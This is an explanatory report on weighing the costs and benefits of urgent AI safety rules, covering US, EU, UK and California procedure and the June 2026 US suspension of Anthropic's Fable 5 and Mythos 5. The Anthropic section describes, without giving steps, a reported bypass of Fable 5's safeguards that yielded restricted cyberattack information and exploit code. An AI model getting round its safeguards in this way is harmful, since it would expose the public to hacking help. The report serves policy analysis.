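# Reviewing the costs and benefits of AI safety rules adopted under urgency

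## What are urgent AI safety rules, and what does it mean to review their costs and benefits?

Governments and AI companies sometimes restrict an AI system within hours or weeks of an alarm, such as a report that users can get past a model's safeguards. They have to decide with little information, before they know whether the danger is real, and a wrong decision does harm either way. Shutting down a harmless system takes it away from people who rely on it, while leaving a dangerous one running may allow an attack.

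An urgent rule is a binding government restriction, or a company's restriction on its own system, adopted faster than the normal procedure allows because the government or company thinks waiting is dangerous. It can be anything from a total ban to a limit on who may log in. Reviewing such a rule means asking what it costs, how much danger it removes and whether another measure would work better.

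### Five forms of urgent rule

The least visible form of urgent rule is a private order to one company. US export law lets the Commerce Department send a single firm a notice, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence to export a named item. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductors bound for China, does not publish them, and often follows them with broader public restrictions. The department probably used the same power to issue the June 2026 order after which Anthropic, a US AI developer, shut off two of its most advanced models.

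A regulator can also issue an emergency order under an existing law, as Italy's data protection authority did against ChatGPT in March 2023. These orders are usually public, but the legislature often wrote the law for another purpose. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare this practice to software patches written on deadline, which work for now but make the next repair harder.

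An interim regulation applies to a whole industry at once. In the United States, an interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Commerce Department issued its "AI diffusion" rule on exports of advanced chips and the most capable models as an interim final rule in January 2025, but gave companies until May to comply with most of it. That month, Just Security notes, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

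Legislatures can also act quickly, as South Korea's National Assembly did in September 2024 when it made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, about a month after reports of Telegram groups trading them had alarmed the country. Companies can pause their own systems too. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature.

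The form of a rule determines how much information a reviewer has. A statute or regulation has a public text and usually some stated reasons. With a private letter or a company's pause, outsiders may have only a press statement. Reviewers need to know what danger a rule was meant to remove before they can estimate its benefit.

### Three ways of weighing a rule

Cost-benefit analysis compares all of a rule's gains and losses, in money where possible, and favours the option with the largest net gain. Risk-benefit analysis compares the dangers and benefits of the regulated activity instead of the rule, not necessarily in money. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1994) defended its premise in *Acceptable Risk*, arguing that nobody should judge a technology's risks apart from its benefits, or without hearing from the people exposed to those risks. Cost-effectiveness analysis calculates what each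 option costs per unit of a single outcome, such as a death or an attack averted.

These methods can give different advice on the same facts. In an invented case, hospitals and software firms use an AI model worth $100 million a month to them. An official learns that outsiders can get past the model's safeguards and that the developer needs a month to repair them. Advisers estimate a 10 percent chance of an attack causing $600 million in losses during that month. The expected loss is therefore $60 million, and each percentage point of probability adds $6 million to it. The official can leave the model alone, suspend it for the month, limit it to verified users, or require a filter that blocks suspicious requests.

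| Option | Cost to users | Fall in the chance of attack | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | $100m | 10 points | $60m | −$40m | $10m |
| Verified users only | $20m | 8 points | $48m | $28m | $2.5m |
| Filter | $3m | 3 points | $18m | $15m | $1m |

A risk-benefit comparison of the model as it stands sets $100 million of benefit against $60 million of expected harm, so the official leaves it running. Cost-effectiveness analysis favours the filter, which has the lowest cost per percentage point of attack risk removed. Cost-benefit analysis favours verified access, which has the largest surplus. The arithmetic is sound in each case, but the risk-benefit comparison left out the middle options, and a cost per point doesn't show how many points are worth removing. If the official had first set a ceiling on the chance of attack of, say,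 2 percent, cost-effectiveness analysis would also have favoured verified access, because it is the cheapest option that meets that limit.

US guidance has changed on whether agencies should do a cost-effectiveness analysis as well as a cost-benefit analysis. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's manual for federal agencies, called for both when a major rule mainly protects health or safety. The 2023 edition made cost-effectiveness analysis optional and encouraged agencies to rely on cost-benefit analysis, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A presidential order in the Federal Register (2025) then directed the office to revoke the 2023 edition and reinstate the 2003 one.

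All three methods depend on the advisers' 10 percent estimate, which is the weakest part of the calculation in an AI emergency. Fischhoff (2015), in *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis*, noted that people must often infer the effects of a new technology long before anyone experiences them, and that unsound inferences can lead to costs far larger than any expected benefit. Analysts normally deal with this by studying a system's parts one at a time, but an official who has only an afternoon has little chance to do that.

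### Baseline, alternatives and who pays

Every figure in the table also depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the rule. If the developer could have repaired the flaw in two days, a month's suspension removes two days of danger and prevents thirty days of use. If rival models have the same flaw, attackers will switch to those, and the suspension removes hardly any danger. According to Just Security, Anthropic held that the vulnerabilities at issue in the June 2026 order were minor and common to other AI models. The order's benefit depends as much on whether that claim is true as on the size of the harm the government feared.

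The choice of alternatives can matter even more. A break-even probability is the chance of the feared harm at which a restriction's expected benefit equals its cost. For the invented suspension, compared with doing nothing, it is one in six, since a one-in-six chance of losing $600 million is an expected loss of $100 million. Compared with verified access, however, suspension costs a further $80 million and removes only the remaining fifth of the danger, so it is the better choice only if the chance of attack exceeds two in three. An official who considers only suspension or doing nothing may therefore suspend when the chance of attack is far too low to justify it.

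Total costs and benefits also don't show how each is distributed. Suspending a model harms its users, while the benefit goes to possible victims of an attack who may never have heard of the model. There is some evidence from medicine that the side effects of protective measures fall unevenly. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) drew on a Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State, which found that injuries from medical care were more common among older and uninsured patients and in hospitals in poor minority neighbourhoods. He observed that these people have less of a voice in the health system. Foreign users of an American AI model have no vote in the country that restricts it, and an analysis that counts only domestic effects would leave them out.

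### Countervailing risk

A restriction can do harm by creating or increasing one danger while reducing another. Risk analysts call the new or increased danger a countervailing risk and the danger being reduced the target risk. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collects case studies of health and environmental policy in which efforts to reduce one risk repeatedly produced others.

Airbags are the standard example. Wiener cites US government figures from 1997 showing that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is about 79 lives saved per death on the driver's side and about five on the passenger's side. A combined total would have looked excellent and hidden the serious problem on the passenger side. Weaker airbags would have killed fewer children but saved fewer adults. It was better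 to reduce both dangers at once, which Graham and Wiener call a "risk-superior" move, by using airbags that adjust to the occupant and requiring children to ride in the back.

Countervailing risk differs from cost. Wiener illustrates the difference with a hospital. Choosing which patients to treat first is a problem of scarce resources, but a drug's side effects would hurt people even if the drug were free and unlimited. In the invented case, the $100 million is a cost. The harm to patients if doctors miss diagnoses during the month without the model is a countervailing risk, which the table leaves out. A rule may also create security risks, since the people who defend computer networks may use the same model that worries the government. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allied countries as having lost cyber capabilities when Anthropic's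 models went offline in June. This is a reporter's summary, not a measurement, but an assessment should look for effects of this kind.

The idea is easy to abuse, because anyone who dislikes a rule can think of a side effect. Wiener warned that some of the trade-offs people cite, including some of his own examples, were "no doubt exaggerated", and he thought three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm. He argued that regulators overlook side effects because each agency focuses on its own mission, the people harmed are often quiet, and looking for side effects takes time and money. An emergency makes that last problem worse.

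### Before and after

Prior assessment examines a rule's expected costs and benefits, and the alternatives to it, before it takes effect, while later review studies the rule's actual effects. Later review matters more for urgent rules because their prior assessment is limited or missing, and even careful forecasts can be wrong. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) noted that later studies may contradict the original estimates, and that a rule can lose its net benefits as technology and science advance. He also observed that people fight hardest over a decision when they think it will be the only one. A credible promise to review the rule should lower the stakes of the first decision.

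Even in a later review, it can be hard to tell whether a restriction worked. If regulators suspend a model and no attack follows, the suspension may have prevented one, or there may never have been one to prevent. Doctors face the same problem when a patient gets worse after treatment, and the Harvard researchers needed trained auditors and detailed protocols to separate injuries caused by care from the course of the illness. They also had thousands of patients to compare, while a reviewer of an AI restriction usually has one case.

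Two legal devices can require a rule to be reconsidered. Under a sunset clause, the rule ends on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. Under a review clause, someone must re-examine the rule by a set date, but it stays in force unless someone changes it. Pennsylvania's constitution has had a sunset clause since 2021, when voters capped a governor's emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. In some areas of US risk regulation, agencies review key standards and the science behind them every five or ten years. Wiener says the drawbacks of either device include the work of gathering data and the uncertainty for people who invested based on the old rule.

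### Two ways of being wrong

An official under time pressure can restrict a safe system or leave a dangerous one in use. With the same evidence, anything that makes an official quicker to restrict will produce more needless restrictions and fewer missed dangers. Better evidence reduces both errors, but it takes time to gather, and if the system is dangerous, people are exposed to the danger in the meantime. Wiener described a similar trade-off for side effects, where he wanted regulators to minimise the sum of "deliberation costs" (the cost of analysing and addressing side effects) and "error costs" (the cost of leaving them unaddressed). The same sum applies to the decision whether to restrict at all.

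Officials may choose which error to risk based more on blame than on the public's losses. Wiener made this point about malpractice law, where doctors who are liable mainly for failing to treat will treat too much, and those liable mainly for side effects will treat too little. Similarly, a minister who expects to lose office over an attack but hear only grumbling over a shutdown has reason to order shutdowns too often. When the developer is powerful and the victims are hypothetical, the minister has reason to order them too rarely.

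Partial mistakes are probably more common than complete ones. A restriction can have the right aim but be far too broad, or be well designed but come a week late.

### Should analysis come first?

The case for acting before there is proof is that people can die during the wait. In 1843 the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes published evidence that childbed fever, a deadly infection of new mothers, was contagious. The medical profession was hostile to him until bacteriologists identified the microbe decades later, even though the precaution doctors were resisting was mostly washing their hands. Wiener, who has spent much of his career urging regulators to study side effects, argues that the case for taking precautions in advance is strongest for dangers that could end civilisation, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. He adds that even then someone must check whether the precaution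 could itself cause a catastrophe.

Some emergency measures, however, were never examined. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to a 1945 Michigan law that let governors extend emergencies indefinitely until the state's supreme court struck it down during the COVID-19 pandemic. It argues that officials should not invoke such powers over AI without independently verified findings, and that each renewal should require a new vote and new evidence. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who want a new federal agency with powers to regulate AI, also distrust improvised orders. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider regulation by presidential initiative less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking. But improvised restrictions do not always last. In Ramzanali and Lenhart's own example, the restrictions that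 the US government sought on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 ended within weeks through informal negotiation.

Part of this dispute is not about speed, since writing an expiry date into an order takes no time. The Cato Institute commentary likewise says its reforms would leave a governor free to respond in the first hours. The conflict is over analysis before a rule takes effect, and whether to wait for that analysis depends on how the danger is spread over time. In the invented case, a 10 percent chance of attack spread evenly over a month comes to about $2 million of expected harm a day. Two days of study that moved the official from suspension to verified access would add at most $4 million in expected harm and improve the outcome by $68 million. If instructions for the attack are already circulating and nearly all the danger falls in the first 48 hours, the same study would probably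 finish after any attack had already happened.

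## When may a government adopt an urgent rule without assessing it first?

Most governments that require new rules to be assessed first also let officials skip or postpone the assessment in an emergency. They differ over who must agree that there is an emergency, how long an unassessed rule may last, and whether anyone must assess it afterwards. The form of the rule also matters in the United States, where a regulation for a whole industry normally needs an assessment but a private letter to one company does not.

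### The normal US procedure

A presidential order, *Executive Order 12866*, requires federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of the available options, including not regulating at all. President Clinton signed it in 1993, and it still applies in amended form. An agency sends a draft of each "significant" rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the Office of Management and Budget, with an explanation of why the rule is needed and an assessment of its effects. If the rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency must also quantify the costs and benefits as far as it can, assess reasonable alternatives and explain why it prefers its own choice. OIRA then has up to 90 days to review the draft. In the invented case of the suspended model, an agency following this procedure would have had to compare suspension with verified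 access and the filter before acting.

Agencies do this analysis under the reinstated 2003 edition of Circular A-4. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites that edition as the current guidance. According to the law firm Sidley's *President Trump's Executive Order Seeks to Reduce Federal Regulation* (2025), the return to the 2003 edition restored discount rates of 3 and 7 percent in place of 2 percent. A discount rate converts future gains and losses into present value. The choice of rate makes almost no difference for a one-month suspension, but a billion-dollar loss thirty years away counts as about $552 million today at 2 percent, $412 million at 3 percent and $131 million at 7 percent. A rule against a distant catastrophe therefore looks less worthwhile under the 2003 edition. According to Sidley, the change also removed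 an instruction to consider effects outside the United States, which matters for any restriction aimed at foreign users.

The duty to consult the public comes from Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments, and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. Under Executive Order 12866, people should usually have at least 60 days to comment. With OIRA's 90 days, these periods can add up to six months, not counting the time to write the rule.

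### The two emergency exceptions

In an emergency, Executive Order 12866 requires an agency that must act faster than normal review allows to notify OIRA as soon as possible and do as much of the assessment as is practicable. The agency must publish its assessment once the rule is out, but the order sets no deadline for finishing whatever was left out. Because the order creates no right enforceable in court, a company harmed by an unassessed emergency rule can complain to OIRA but can't sue under the order to obtain the missing analysis.

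The statute provides an exception to public comment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016) explains that an agency may skip notice and comment if it finds "for good cause" that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". With good cause, it can also skip the 30-day wait. It must state its reasons in the published rule. In practice, agencies call comment impracticable when they face a legal deadline, unnecessary when they are making a technical correction, and contrary to the public interest in an emergency.

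The two exceptions are separate, so an agency with good cause to skip public comment may still have to estimate what the rule will cost.

### How often agencies skip notice

US agencies have issued rules without prior notice for decades. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Federal Rulemaking*, found that about half of the 4,658 final regulatory actions in 1997 had no prior notice. Most of these concerned administrative or technical matters, but they included 11 of that year's 61 major rules, which are rules with a large economic effect, such as $100 million or more a year.

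GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) used a random sample of 1,338 rules from 2003 to 2010 and estimated that agencies had skipped prior notice for about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules. Agencies cited good cause for 77 percent of the major rules issued without prior notice.

In its latest count, published in 2026, GAO identified 128 rules issued without prior notice among 1,177 major rules from January 2013 to January 2025, or about 11 percent. GAO looked only at rules that agencies had labelled interim final or direct final (a direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless someone objects). It therefore missed other final rules that skipped notice, so the figure doesn't show that agencies had become more cautious since the 2012 report. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules, or 71 percent. They gave the public interest as a reason in 75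 of those cases and called comment unnecessary in 13.

The 2026 report also shows that agencies included economic analysis less often when they hurried. Before the COVID-19 emergency, 38 of 41 interim rules included some information on expected costs or benefits. Only 18 of the 55 interim rules that agencies issued to provide relief from the pandemic did. After the emergency, 14 of 15 interim rules did.

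One programme accounts for most of that drop. Thirty of the rules without economic information came from the Small Business Administration and set the terms of emergency payroll loans. Of the remaining 25 relief rules, 18 (72 percent) had economic information. Most agencies kept producing at least some analysis during the pandemic. GAO did not assess the quality of the analysis or whether the emergencies justified the haste.

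Agencies are less reliable about returning to a rule later. They asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules, usually received some, and nearly always considered them when they issued a final rule. But they issued no final rule for 64 of the 116. In the earlier period, GAO found 26 major rules on which agencies had asked for comments and then neither answered them nor issued a follow-up. One of these rules defined a pre-existing condition under the Affordable Care Act and drew 4,627 comments. GAO argued that not responding was a missed opportunity because agencies that did answer comments often improved their rules.

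### Export controls

The US government is likely to use export law when it wants to restrict an AI model quickly. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export-control functions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that cover notice, comment and judicial review. The Commerce Department therefore doesn't need good cause to skip public comment, and a company can't use that Act to ask a judge to strike down an export restriction as arbitrary.

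The exemption is old, but it used to come with a stronger expectation of consultation. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that the export law of 1979 was the only major export statute to shield Commerce's actions from this kind of judicial review. In a section of that law, the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress said it intended export regulations to go out for public comment, where practicable, before taking effect. Section 4821, part of the 2018 export law, has no such statement, though it does require advance notice to congressional committees, as PolicyRisk's *Administrative Procedure*, a summary of the section, points out.

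Executive Order 12866 still applies to many export rules. It exempts regulations that concern a military or foreign affairs function, except those on exporting "non-defense articles and services". A general rule on exporting commercial chips or AI models therefore needs an assessment if it is significant. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule on advanced chips from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is accordingly classed as significant in official data.

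The order covers only statements of "general applicability", so it does not cover a letter to one company. An is-informed letter needs neither public comment nor an assessment, however much it costs. Commerce could use such a letter to impose a shutdown that costs users $100 million in a month, without the analysis it would have to do for a regulation that costs the same amount in a year.

The general rule that follows such a letter may also skip prior comment. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes notices to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022, followed by a public rule on 7 October. Both that rule and the Bureau of Industry and Security's revision of it a year later were interim final rules. A separate 2025 order requires agencies to offset the cost of new rules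 by cutting old ones, but Sidley notes that it exempts rules related to national security.

A hurried export rule can be seriously reasoned even without a detailed forecast. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and more easily strip out its safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. It exempted less powerful models because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a control would not have worked. The bureau therefore addressed the baseline question from the invented case before it acted.

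The bureau also left out open-weight models, which anyone can download. It judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks for now, and gave small safety-research groups and translation software companies as examples. But its discussion of model weights includes no probability of harm and no dollar figure. Readers can follow the argument, but without these numbers they can't work out how much the risk would have to grow before the bureau should change its mind.

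### The European Union, Britain and California

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, follows rules it wrote for itself. Its Better Regulation Guidelines of 2021 call for an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. The Commission can exempt urgent proposals, and it decides which ones are urgent, but its staff should then publish the supporting evidence within three months of the proposal. This is stricter than the American order, which has no deadline.

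In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the European Commission had prepared three hurried proposals, on companies' sustainability reporting, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission had not properly justified the urgency. It had given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal. Anjinho accepted that the Commission must sometimes move fast, but wanted it to apply exemptions from its usual procedures predictably.

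Governments also use urgency to loosen or remove rules, as the sustainability and farm proposals show. In the United States, GAO describes an April 2025 memorandum in which the president told agencies to complete certain repeals without notice and comment where the good cause exception allows it. Removing a protection in a hurry can do as much harm as imposing a restriction that way, and the case for assessing it first is the same.

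In Britain, the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 lets the government leave out measures lasting less than 12 months when it assesses and reports what regulation costs business. This exemption is sensible for a single short rule, but ministers can adopt several in a row. England's first coronavirus lockdown regulations took effect in March 2020 without a full impact assessment, and a series of temporary regulations kept some restrictions in place for most of the next 16 months.

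California subjects emergency regulations to outside review and a time limit. A state agency that wants one must give specific facts showing that it needs to act immediately to avoid serious harm. Expediency or speculation isn't enough under the state's Government Code. A separate body, the Office of Administrative Law, has ten days to accept or reject the regulation. An approved regulation lapses after 180 days unless the agency completes the normal procedure. The agency can renew it twice, for 90 days each time, if it has made substantial progress on a permanent rule.

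The ban on speculation could make urgent AI rules hard to justify, since the feared attack has often never happened. An agency would probably need test results, such as evidence that users can get past a model's safeguards and obtain dangerous help that they could not easily find elsewhere. That standard is hard to meet on the first day of an alarm, but it is reasonable for a restriction that lasts six months.

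### The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models

A prior assessment can also omit a law's most important parts. The Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring, and the Commission estimated compliance costs of about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth around €170,000. The Commission did not estimate costs for developers of general-purpose models, because the proposal gave them no duties of their own.

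EU governments began discussing such duties in late 2021. In their joint position of December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT, they proposed that the Commission decide later how to apply the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The European Parliament instead wrote duties directly into the law in its position of June 2023, and the final deal of December 2023 did the same. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, must also evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

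Parliament and the governments do not appear to have published the promised impact assessment of the final duties. They had no firm obligation to, because a 2016 agreement with the Commission lets them decide when assessing their own substantial amendments is appropriate and necessary. The 2021 estimates are no substitute, since the cost of checking a hiring tool is a poor guide to the cost of testing a model that took months to train.

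Lawmakers did not adopt these duties urgently. They debated them for around two years while developers lobbied, and the duties did not apply until August 2025. Long debate can expose bad ideas even without a formal study. But nobody had to show what a threshold ten times higher or lower would have cost, or how much danger it would have left.

### The American measures of 2026

The White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before Anthropic shut off its two models. Its binding parts apply to the government. Agencies had 30 or 60 days to strengthen their computer defences, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier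 model".

AI developers have no duties under the order. They may ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers could decline to take part and that a review might be too short to find the risks.

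The order contains no estimate of costs or benefits. The only cost it assigns is that of its own publication, which the Department of War must pay. The Congressional Research Service noted that it was unclear how agencies would fund the new work. These omissions do not violate Executive Order 12866, which applies to agency rules with the force of law, not to presidential orders or voluntary arrangements.

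Officials weighed some of the costs and benefits informally. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview by the British law firm Slaughter and May with American lawyers, reports that the administration pulled an earlier version in May over fears that it would hold back innovation, and then cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30. Companies had argued that a longer review would slow product releases, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* also reports. The companies may well have been right, but the order gives no figure for what the shorter window saves or for what testers might miss with 60 fewer days.

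The details of the voluntary scheme were due by 1 August. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that sources could not say how the government would define covered models or who would review them. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the government had still not published the framework, and that it was unclear which models it covered and who had access to it. Without the text, outsiders can't estimate the framework's costs for themselves.

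In September the framework also had no public standard for reporting incidents, according to Axios. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill drafted in June, would require certain developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department. The administration announced its own incident-reporting requirement in October. Executive Order 14409 gives the administration no power to demand such reports from developers, so to bind them the requirement would need another legal basis, such as an existing statute or a contract.

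It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. In a further commentary, the Cato Institute cites a remark by Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Conner's title calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. If developers take part because they fear another shutdown, the delays cost them as much as they would under a mandatory rule. The evidence for this is still thin and rests mostly on one official's remark and the June order itself. But US law makes this kind of pressure attractive to officials because they can apply it without a cost-benefit assessment. The June order did not need one because it bound a company without setting a general rule, and the framework did not need one because it formally binds no company.

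### Are the exceptions justified?

Advance notice can cause the harm that officials want to prevent. In *DeRieux v. Five Smiths* (1974), a US appeals court accepted this as a reason for imposing a price freeze without notice, because sellers who knew it was coming would have rushed to raise their prices. Similarly, if an AI regulator proposed to suspend a model because of a particular flaw and then took comments for 60 days, it would tell attackers about the flaw and how long they had to exploit it. If model weights leaked, the damage could be permanent because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned, a single leak would be hard to contain.

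This is a good reason to skip public comment but a weak reason to skip analysis, because officials can compare the options in private and ask cleared experts or the developer for information. Only a shortage of time justifies acting without any estimate, and the shortage may not last long.

Under ordinary administrative law, courts can check whether an emergency is real. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the government's claim of good cause for rules adopted after the September 11 attacks, which let aviation officials revoke the licences of pilots considered a security threat. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court rejected a claim of good cause for an interim rule that let an engine maker keep selling engines that broke emission limits if it paid penalties. The company had foreseen the problem, and the judges did not think its difficulties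 amounted to an emergency. Because a court may reject their claims, agencies have a reason to write down their evidence before they act.

Export controls lack this check, which is the core of the Cato Institute's complaint that the government can take a model off the market without publishing its reasons or allowing an appeal. The institute's claim that a company cannot go to court probably goes too far. Section 4821 removes review under the Administrative Procedure Act, but it doesn't mention constitutional claims, and a company could also argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Either argument would concern whether the government was allowed to act, so a judge could still uphold an order whose costs far exceeded its benefits.

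Urgency is also a weak reason for not assessing a rule once the urgent period is over. According to Slaughter and May, the government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models 18 days after the company shut them off, except for limits on foreign organisations' use of one model. That was enough time to roughly compare a full suspension with narrower limits.

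## What happened when the United States suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been out for three days. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the government dropped the order after 18 days. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) called it the first time the US had used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The order was a private letter, but it is unusually well documented because Bloomberg published the text within four days and a senior official later answered questions about it in Congress.

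### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its users' requests and, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), diverted those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The public was therefore using a model with exceptional hacking ability, and only the safeguards prevented people from using that ability.

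On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that Amazon researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable 5, according to media reports that Nolan collected. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence for any foreign national to use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick also threatened prosecution.

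The order covered only foreign nationals, but blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. Under the "deemed export" rule, according to the law firm Steptoe, giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. By midnight, the company had disabled both models worldwide, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order. Its other models stayed available.

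A reviewer should probably count the losses of American users against the order rather than against Anthropic's choice to shut the models down for everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggested that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But Anthropic had less than seven hours before midnight, and a partial block would have been hard, partly because customers had built the models into internal tools and automated systems that foreign colleagues might use (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A few days' grace might have let Anthropic verify at least some business customers, though it would also have left the models running during those days.

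### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the government's account on X that weekend. He said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the control. Nolan reports that senior officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and saw the order as a last resort. Another official told Axios that rival models did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed Mythos's level of ability.

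*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by lawyers at Mayer Brown on Mondaq, summarises public reports of what worried the government. The bypass reportedly gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown software vulnerabilities and writing working exploits for them. Semafor's unnamed sources also said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had.

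Anthropic is an interested party, since it loses sales when a model is unavailable and reputation if its safeguards look weak. It said that the letter contained no details of the security concern, that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that officials had never raised Chinese access with it. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the model offline and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

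Anthropic said on 12 June that it had seen the bypass used to find a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), written after the company reviewed Amazon's report with the government, added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. It also said that testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a "universal jailbreak", meaning a bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

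The two sides contradict each other about how much warning Anthropic received, and apparently about whether the vulnerabilities were already known, but their main arguments are compatible. The official who spoke to Axios compared the underlying model's full ability with that of rival models, while Anthropic compared only what the bypass had drawn out of it. Fable 5 could have been far more capable than other models without the bypass exposing anything those models could not do.

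The danger therefore depended on whether someone could have extended a narrow bypass to the model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's tests on other models don't show whether this was possible, because they only repeated Amazon's examples. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, provides better evidence. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, a wider breach was unlikely even before the suspension. However, the public knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic, whose safeguards CAISI was testing.

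Anthropic complained that the June order lacked a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts, but it did not object to the government having a power to block models. Amodei had proposed such a power himself earlier that month, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) recounts. He wanted it to depend on third-party assessment, cover only four kinds of risk, including cybersecurity, and come with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Forecast International observed that the government had acted on one of those four risks and apparently on an outside party's findings.

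Some critics also questioned the motive. The administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the same administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security.

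### The legal basis

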